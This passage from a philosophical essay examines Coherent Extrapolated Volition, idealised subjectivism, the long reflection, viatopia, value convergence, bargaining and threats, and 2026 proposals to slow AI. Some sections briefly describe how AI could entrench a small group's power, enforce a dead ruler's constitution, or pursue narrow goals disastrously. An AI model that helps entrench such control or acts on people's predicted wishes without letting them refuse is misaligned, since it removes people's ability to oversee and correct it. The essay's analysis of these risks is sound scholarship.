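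Rosati's main argument, as Norlin (1995) explains it in a review of her paper, is that an adviser who fully appreciated very different lives would have no stable personality left to prefer any of them. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, for example, also means choosing which feelings to develop. We therefore can't compare such lives as we might compare flavours of ice cream, from the "birds-eye point of view" that Rosati says we imagine. She adds that even if such an adviser existed, the actual person might not care what it wanted, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

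Norlin points out that Rosati shows the adviser is very hard to imagine but does not prove it impossible. He suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest account, based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Some comparisons are also easy to make without a perfect adviser. A commenter on Gwern's outline, for example, judged a day spent with a good book better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another commenter replied that easy cases do not show that every case has an answer.

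CEV may have to meet a lower standard than the philosophers' theory. The pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author argue that the theory has to define what is good for someone, and so must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV is a way of estimating it. They suggest that an AI could simulate many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and have them vote and trade with one another. No version would then need to live every life or be given amnesia. They admit that no version could compare all the lives, and that choosing the versions at random might produce "a vote by the mad". The versions might also decide that the original, more limited person would be better off dead, which is another of Sobel's worries.

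In a comment on their essay, Yudkowsky compared the task to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the computer to make good moves is useless, but once the programmer has defined winning, the computer can look for moves that approximate perfect play. This is a fair defence against the complaint that CEV is too hard to calculate, but it doesn't address Sobel and Rosati's doubt that anyone has defined what would count as winning for CEV. Treating CEV as a method of estimation only postpones their question, because the thing being estimated still has to be defined.

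### Why idealise at all?

A subjectivist about value thinks that things are good for people because people want them. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should then care what people would want if they were better informed. He compared this with checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the watch can be wrong about the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, improving desires before consulting them makes sense if they are a guide to what is already good. A subjectivist denies that they are, and so seems to have no reason to improve them.

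One reply is that informed desires give more believable answers than actual ones. Enoch thought this was not enough, because many theories could be adjusted to give believable answers. He was more lenient towards philosophers who openly say they are revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealising, although he had attacked full information himself. He compares it to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might make sure that the person is equally hungry each time, cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order. These steps ensure that the person is reacting to what each flavour really tastes like, without assuming that one flavour is the right one to like. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a mistaken picture of something is not fully a desire for that thing. A woman who longs to marry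 her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be miserable together, wants a marriage that isn't available. So a subjectivist can correct her picture of the marriage without assuming that anything is good independently of what she wants.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only part of Yudkowsky's definition. It supports "knew more", and perhaps "thought faster" where thinking helps someone see what an option involves. It doesn't support making people more like the people they wish they were, because that changes what they want instead of showing them more clearly what they are choosing. For example, the soldier who would like to lose his pity may already know exactly what he is doing to his prisoners. Sobel also grants that the answer is weaker where no one could accurately picture all the options, and in 2009 he still considered the 1990s objections serious.

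### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long treated idealised subjectivism as his best guess about what value is. He now thinks it can't supply the authoritative standard some people hope for, partly because a fully informed version of him would be so strange. He imagines a Joe with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light but can't explain why. This Joe says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The actual Joe has no obvious way to tell whether the speaker is a wiser version of himself or an alien.

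To choose between such advisers, he would need to know which process of idealisation is the right one. Answering that it is the one his idealised self would choose is circular, because he would first need a process for idealising himself. It is like saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote under the best voting system. The idealised self's approval of the process is not enough either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing, much as Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his craving. If he relies instead on the process he favours now, he trusts his present opinions about idealisation more than his other values, and those opinions may be mistaken too.

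Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004. He wrote that you can't ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser unless you already have some definition. He proposed working in steps. The AI first gives a person more knowledge and faster thought and asks that person to define wisdom. It then extrapolates someone wiser in that sense, asks again, and keeps track of the growing distance from the original person. This avoids the circularity, but the result still depends on where the steps begin. He accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and said he didn't mind as long as each was a nice place to live.

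Carlsmith's second problem, indeterminacy, can arise even when everyone agrees on the process. Suppose a nurse called Ines has no firm view about self-sacrifice and plans to read two books. One is the memoir of a doctor who gave up everything to treat strangers in an epidemic. The other is a novel whose hero discovers that his sacrifices were a way of being admired. If Ines reads the memoir first, it moves her, the novel's hero then seems to her to be making excuses, and she ends up valuing service above her own comfort. If she reads the novel first, she learns to look for vanity in sacrifice, finds it throughout the memoir, and ends up thinking that people should live for their own projects. In both cases she has read the same books, made no factual mistake and would defend how she reached her view.

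A simple model with invented numbers shows that more reading need not help. Her view lies on a scale from −1, contempt for self-sacrifice, to +1, devotion to it, and starts at 0. The memoir is at +1 and the novel at −1. A book moves her view halfway towards its own position if she is neutral or already leans towards it, but only a tenth of the way if she leans against it.

| Order of reading | After the first book | After both books | After rereading both in the same order |
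|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir, then novel | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Novel, then memoir | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.51 |

Real people may be less stubborn, and some orders of reading may be better than others. But someone has to decide which orders are better, and Ines's two future selves would disagree. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition has spread, and the AI should keep both options open. That is sensible if she is choosing how to spend her own life, but less useful when a decision can't wait, such as whether to send her into an epidemic tomorrow. And if each person's reflected values are indefinite, there is also no definite answer to whether different people's reflected values would agree.

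The third problem is passivity. Someone who thinks she should do whatever a fully informed version of herself would do can treat every hard choice as a matter of prediction. Now suppose she becomes fully informed. On her view, she should do whatever she would do in this situation, but what she would do is try to do what she should. She can go around this loop forever unless she simply chooses. Carlsmith concludes that the facts about our possible selves do not settle our values, so we have to create them in part by choosing. One of his friends was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to.

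Choosing in this way need not be arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its own mind and founding a civilisation, and he trusts its values less as it becomes harder to understand. He would still want to hear its advice, but he would feel free to refuse it.

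### What is left of the proposal

These objections don't undermine the case of Fred. He wants the diamond, is wrong about where it is, and would accept the correction at once if someone told him. Most of the objections concern longer extrapolations, which change a person's tastes and character as well as their knowledge of the facts.

Idealised selves who disagree about what to do can also still agree on much of what to avoid. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats, so both would be mistakes for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about what to do instead. The two versions of Ines could not agree on how to live, but neither would want an AI to turn her into paperclips. This supports Yudkowsky's early view that prevention should need less agreement than action, and his later decision to leave that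 rule out of the starting procedure looks like a mistake.

Yudkowsky wrote that CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. He did not make the claim, which fails, that extrapolation could reveal a person's true values and that the person should then obey them. He thought it unlikely that one grand theory would settle what people should care about, so they would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He guessed that people would want only emergency first aid from the AI and would take over by direct vote once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

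But Carlsmith can listen to his ghosts and refuse their advice, whereas people living under CEV might have no chance to refuse. The AI would act on their predicted wishes, and Yudkowsky thought it should not argue with them or even show them its reasoning, so that they would keep inventing their own philosophies. The same extrapolation that the objections call into question would also determine how much first aid they received and when it ended. That may be acceptable if the alternative is extinction. For decisions that can wait, an AI could instead show people what several better-informed versions of themselves would say, explain why those versions disagree, and let the people decide. But like the moral graph's interviewer, it could influence the decision, in this case by choosing which possible selves to present and how to present them.

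## The long reflection: settling values before using the power

Yudkowsky's proposal would have an AI predict where people's thinking might lead. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill would have people do the thinking themselves, in a period they call the long reflection, before anyone makes an irreversible choice about the future. If it worked, it would answer the argument about power, because people would examine their values before making such choices.

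### Safety, then thought, then action

*The Precipice* sets out a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It then holds the long reflection, and only then acts on its conclusions.

Safety has to come first because even a small risk adds up over a long period. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years. Ord therefore wants the risk to keep falling. If it started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

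The second phase is supposed to produce a final answer about which future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes a passage from the book in which Ord allows for several kinds of answer. It might be the moral truth, if there is such a thing, or the view everyone would reach under an ideal process of reflection. If people still disagreed, they would look for the future that best reconciled their remaining views. An endnote discusses deals in which people with different worldviews divide up the galaxies.

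Ord guesses that the long reflection would be worth centuries or more. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an overview on a discussion site about how to do the most good, collects estimates that range from centuries to millions of years. Felix Stocker's essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill's picture of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. MacAskill considers that a short time because humanity may last for billions of years. Spending 10,000 years out of one billion is like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

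His main reason for waiting is that people today probably make moral mistakes they can't see, which is also why Yudkowsky argued against writing a fixed list of principles into an AI. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, but he defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues, makes the same point using space travel. If humans had settled other stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they did it today, they might take factory farming.

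AI could supply arguments and information during the long reflection, but MacAskill wants people to make the final judgement, at least at first. In a 2018 interview he said it would be reckless to tell an obedient superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find.

### Rules, enforcement and an end date

Ord proposes that people put off major irreversible changes. The usual example is settling other star systems, because nobody could easily call the settlers back. People could still cure diseases, write novels and vote out their governments. Redesigning the human mind is a harder case. MacAskill suggested that the people doing the reflecting might have enhanced their intelligence, but as Stocker notes, whether to do that is one of the main questions they are meant to answer.

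The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could draw the line. The 2021 forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts his criticism. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. This is a strong objection to freezing society as a whole, but a weaker one to banning a short list of acts, such as launching ships to other stars, which governments could probably detect. However, a short list would not prevent the slow changes, which might settle the future as much as any launch would.

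In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord describes what humanity would do if it could act as a single agent. It would deal with immediate dangers, put safeguards in place against future ones, and then decide how to use its resources. He does not say who would enforce this. When the interviewers asked whether the long reflection would just look like politics, he agreed that people would fight over it. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, and he thinks current political debate falls far short of that.

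Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone to the agreement, since whoever broke it first might gain a great deal. Suppose 20 groups can settle the galaxy. Each would gain 10 by going first, 15 if everyone waited until the end, and nothing if another group went first. All of them would prefer that everyone wait. But if each group is 95% likely to keep its word, the chance that the other 19 all do so is only 38%, so waiting is worth about 5.7, less than the 10 from going first. A group that works this out will go first, and once the others realise this, they will trust each other even less.

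Treaties with inspections eased a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and they might do so here. But they would have to last for the centuries Ord has in mind, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only 58 years old.

Stocker's best objection is that humanity might have to make some of its most important choices before it reaches the period meant for considering them. Removing the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and either could be very hard to undo. He is right that safety and reflection can't be wholly separate stages, because people have to do some of the thinking while they are still making themselves safe.

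It is also unclear who would decide that the reflection was over. Hanson points out that if ending it required a broad consensus, a small group could veto the end forever, and people who had grown up in a static world of debate might come to think it was ideal. A simple majority vote would avoid the veto but let the majority impose its values when that mattered most. A fixed date would give any group that liked the current state of the argument a reason to stall. Stocker adds that if people could spend 10,000 years doing philosophy together, they might see no reason to stop.

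Even a consensus might leave people out. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that participants will conclude that anyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, and the post replies that most people alive during the Renaissance had no part in it.

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since said he did not mean the long reflection as an exact proposal, and nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years. The essay suggests that with AI's help, people might make more progress in a few years than in 1,000 years without it. A shorter period would be much easier to enforce, and the people who began it could expect to see it end. But people can check an argument only at human speed. If AI did 1,000 years of philosophy in three, most people would have to take the result on trust, which is what MacAskill wanted to avoid.

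### Viatopia

MacAskill proposed a broader aim than the long reflection in *Viatopia* (January 2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might change once AI surpasses people. He uses "viatopia" for a halfway stage at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Lost travellers can similarly climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia could be, and MacAskill now thinks there may be others.

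MacAskill contrasts the idea with two older ones. Utopians decide what a perfect society would be and aim for it. He thinks their record is terrible, because later generations have found most of their perfect societies repellent, starting with the one in Plato's *Republic*. Other thinkers, including Karl Popper, would rather fix the most urgent problems one at a time and do without a grand vision. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. People will have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first, and they can't decide that without some idea of where they are heading.

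To describe a good waystation, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect, and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

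Viatopia is less demanding than the long reflection because it doesn't require a pause, and people could move towards it gradually. But abundance, technology and coordination would be just as useful to a well-organised tyranny, so the proposal depends mostly on the conditions for steering, which are its vaguest part. Two of these conditions also conflict. MacAskill wants to keep options open, but he also wants the structures that do this to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Protecting institutions in this way closes off one option. This small lock-in may be worthwhile, but people would have to accept it before the reflection had finished.

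### Would people agree in the end?

A long reflection would be far more useful if it led people's values to converge, but MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse doubt that it would. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from a claim they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People could still reach one of those futures if enough of them aimed at it, just as engineers manage to build aircraft because they are trying to, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

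They call the most hopeful possibility WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational. It is widespread if most people with power take part, accurate if they arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good, and motivational if that view significantly affects what they do. They must be motivated by a wish to do whatever is best. If a woman who gives to a donkey sanctuary learns that her money would do more good elsewhere, she will switch if her aim is to do the most good, but carry on if she gives because she loves donkeys.

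If good conditions reliably produced this kind of convergence, even a world dictator would probably discover what was best and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and this agreement is one argument for optimism. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them reveals little about what people ultimately want. One person might think that only pleasure matters, and another that what matters is getting what one wants. Both would like to cure malaria. But with enough power over minds and bodies, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which nobody has many desires left, and the second might regard that as a disaster.

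Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government put heavy pressure on the church to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation that it should do so, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy. A society might lose some of its consensus if nobody needed their neighbours' approval.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main analogy compares people doing moral thinking to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles, a difference of five degrees in direction puts them nearly nine miles apart. On this view, people agree today partly because they have done so little moral thinking. Technology could make their views diverge more, since some people might remain much as they are while others redesigned their minds or took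 advice from very different AI systems.

The image works only if nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If they were all climbing the same hill, they would get closer together as they walked. Whether reflection would bring people's values together therefore depends largely on whether there is a moral truth that careful thinkers tend to find, though Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence would be doubtful either way.

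If there is such a truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't care, or that people avoid learning it because they suspect what they would have to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to someone who buys their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would no longer see a reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

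If there is no such truth, people's conclusions depend on where they start and how they prefer to reflect. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant, or which kinds of mind should have them. They would be unlikely to pick the same experience from among those that future technology could create.

The other argument for optimism is moral progress. Prevailing views about slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved over the past few centuries, and perhaps whatever caused this will continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence. People today judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. The trend may also have been partly an accident of who industrialised first and who won the world wars, or a result of economic conditions that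 advanced AI would end. The World Values Survey results also make it unclear whether values are still converging.

They also point out that many of the groups that gained rights did so by speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds couldn't speak up for themselves either if their designers had made them enjoy their servitude.

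All this makes complete agreement look unlikely, but whether that matters depends on how narrow the target is. If many different futures would be excellent, people need to agree on much less, perhaps only on what to avoid, and Carlsmith's idealised selves could agree on that much.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill said that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in the essay, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them more closely. The figure is a personal judgement, not based on a dataset or model. It is also an average, so 5% could mean a one-in-twenty chance of the best possible future and otherwise nothing of value, or the certainty of a future one-twentieth as good as the best.

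In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse warned against reading such figures too bleakly, because a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than anything people have known, and all its joy would be real.

### Bargains and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in bargaining. Groups that never agree about what is good can still make deals that each prefers to no deal. Someone who cares a lot about recycling might promise to stop dropping litter if a neighbour who hates litter starts to recycle. On a larger scale, people with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into a place they would love to live in, while a group that wants as many happy beings as possible takes the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

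Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups at once. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each owns half of everything. If they work separately, each gets half of what it would get by owning everything. If they can create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, each might get 90%. Sharing resources this way works badly for groups whose values are similar but exclusive. Two religions that each value worship of only their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

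The hardest cases are groups that always want more of something very specific. A group that wants as many instances as possible of one particular experience loses something with every galaxy it gives up, and is unlikely to get anything in exchange that makes up for the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that such values will become more common as people grow richer. Once people have all the food they want, for example, they may spend further wealth on desires that have no limit, such as building shrines to themselves.

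A bargain could be harder to strike after a long and prosperous reflection than it is now, which may be a reason not to wait too long. Many people today would be satisfied with a share of ordinary comforts. Once they have these in abundance, whatever they still want will be harder to satisfy. On the other hand, people who bargain early may trade away things they would have come to value.

Threats could ruin all of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he hands them over, he will think the world is worse than it would have been without her, because he either loses resources or, if she carries out her threat, the animals suffer. If kinder people are less willing to make threats, they may lose most of what they have to people who do make them, even if nobody ever carries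 one out.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on many moral views, carrying out a small number of threats could destroy most of the future's value. Suppose people spend 99% of all resources well and 1% on carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh the good, as in Cederborg's example of the 1% who want to create a hell.

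A law against such threats is the obvious remedy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would accept one or that it would last. They admit they have not studied the problem closely. Few people have published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

Bargaining also requires many groups to have something to bargain with. If only a few people hold power, the best values may have no one to represent them. Majority rule doesn't solve this, because a majority could ban something that it mildly dislikes and a minority treasures.

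### An even deeper atheism

In the essay "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith considers how much people should fear one another if reflection leaves them with different values. He begins with Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. A powerful AI whose goals left out a single thing, such as people's dislike of boredom, might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever.

Two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life but different ones at the extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, giving to charity is good under both religious and secular moralities, but pursuing them to their limits might mean filling the universe with hymns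 in one case and drugged rats in the other.

This whole argument applies to humans as well as machines. Human minds also have competing drives, and how people resolve the conflicts between them depends on small details. If slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimisation, then another person's values could be as disastrous as an AI's, even after that person has thought carefully. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of repeated bliss, which makes them almost as dangerous as a misaligned AI by Yudkowsky's standards. Someone who fully accepted this reasoning would not trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves a year from now, since a book or a love affair might have changed them slightly by then.

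Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. He argues that some common assumptions about AI lead toward this view unless some further claim blocks the inference. One such claim is that people's values converge on reflection, but he calls it convenient and says nobody has properly defended it.

A better reply is that people can share and need not maximise anything. Carlsmith points out that much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent becomes a dictator and maximises its own values across the whole universe. People have always had different values and lived alongside others they would not trust with absolute power, and laws, rivals, and checks and balances usually stop anyone from getting it. A commenter on the essay adds that if other people's different values were such a threat,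 every birth would be bad news for everyone already alive, which is hard to believe.

Carlsmith does not think a balance of power is enough. If the world were divided among many AI systems that each wanted a different kind of office supply, there might be no people left, even without a dictator. Those who want good things must have enough power to protect those things.

Sharing may also be harder than it sounds. If most people are content with a modest share and a few want everything, the few have more reason to buy, save and expand, so over time they could come to own most of the universe without breaking any rule. Great wealth may not make people more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. The reply to the deeper atheism is therefore good as long as some institution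 keeps the shares from becoming too unequal.

### How the future could close

People can reflect usefully only while their choices stay open, and those choices could close in several ways. Extinction is the simplest. A small group could also take control and use AI to keep it. Amodei warned that such a group would depend on few people who might refuse an order. A ruler could even extend his rule beyond his death by leaving obedient AI systems to enforce his constitution.

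Lock-in could also come from agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. This would help groups trade even if they don't trust each other, but it would also make a foolish bargain permanent. Parents might design children who could never doubt the family's faith. Some ideas might be so persuasive, and leave so little room for doubt, that nobody who adopted them would ever give them up.

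A lock-in can happen without anyone choosing it. If the groups that grow fastest keep displacing the others, competition will determine the future, even if nearly everyone would have preferred something else.

Settling space could make any of these outcomes much harder to reverse, which is why many versions of the long reflection forbid it. But any of them could also happen on Earth during the reflection. A society that could prevent them all for centuries would be the most able to hold a long reflection, but it would also have the least need for one, because it would already have avoided most of the worst futures.

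### Who pays for the delay

Delay also leads to preventable deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced technology could prevent half of those deaths, each decade of delay would mean 300 million more deaths. Ord's version would not necessarily cause this many, because it allows medical research to continue, but a pause in AI development might.

Stocker also argues that a 10,000-year reflection would last about 500 generations, and that most of the people who lived through it would make sacrifices for descendants they would never meet. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others can dance on the floor above.

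By the same arithmetic, a delay that makes AI safer can be worthwhile. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points saves about 32 million lives on average. That would slightly outweigh the 30 million deaths from a year's delay, even if future generations count for nothing. This argument does not justify the long reflection, which is supposed to begin after the danger has passed. That delay would have to be justified by preventing a bad lock-in or improving the distant future, and people who doubt that reflection improves values will not expect it to do either.

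One alternative is to reflect and act at the same time. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, so humanity should think about its values as it expands. Stocker likewise doubts that philosophers do their best work cut off from events. They may be right about most choices, but people can learn by trying things only if they can stop when the result is bad, so this is a poor way to approach the few choices that can't be undone.

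### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In 2026 the idea of slowing AI down moved from philosophy into politics. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which outlined a law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

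The letter calls for a way to control the speed of AI progress, and every measure in Amodei's plan deals with whether a system is dangerous. Both belong to Ord's first phase, and neither sets aside time for people to work out what they want. A test showing that a model reliably follows instructions would not settle which instructions people ought to give.

MacAskill's 10,000 years would also be about 40,000 times as long as Amodei's 90 days. AI might narrow the gap. If it could do 1,000 years of human thinking in three years, it could do about 80 years of it in 90 days. But people would need to know they could trust the new model before relying on its moral arguments, and they would still be finding that out during the 90 days.

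Even a 90-day wait raises suspicion about who benefits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use the law to protect established companies. Amodei runs one of those companies, although the plan would restrict it too. A body that could hold back the whole world for centuries would face much more suspicion.

Some people want to pause AI development partly for the sake of values. In the *Better Futures* thread, one participant argued for stopping now and using the time to work out how to make AI good at moral reasoning, so that the first human-level systems are critical advisers and don't just tell people what they want to hear. Another preferred an international pause in two years' time, because AI would by then be able to help with these questions, which might make the pause ten times as useful. This participant conceded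 that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely. Waiting for better AI is also risky because the companies and governments that own it will by then have more power and more to lose by stopping.
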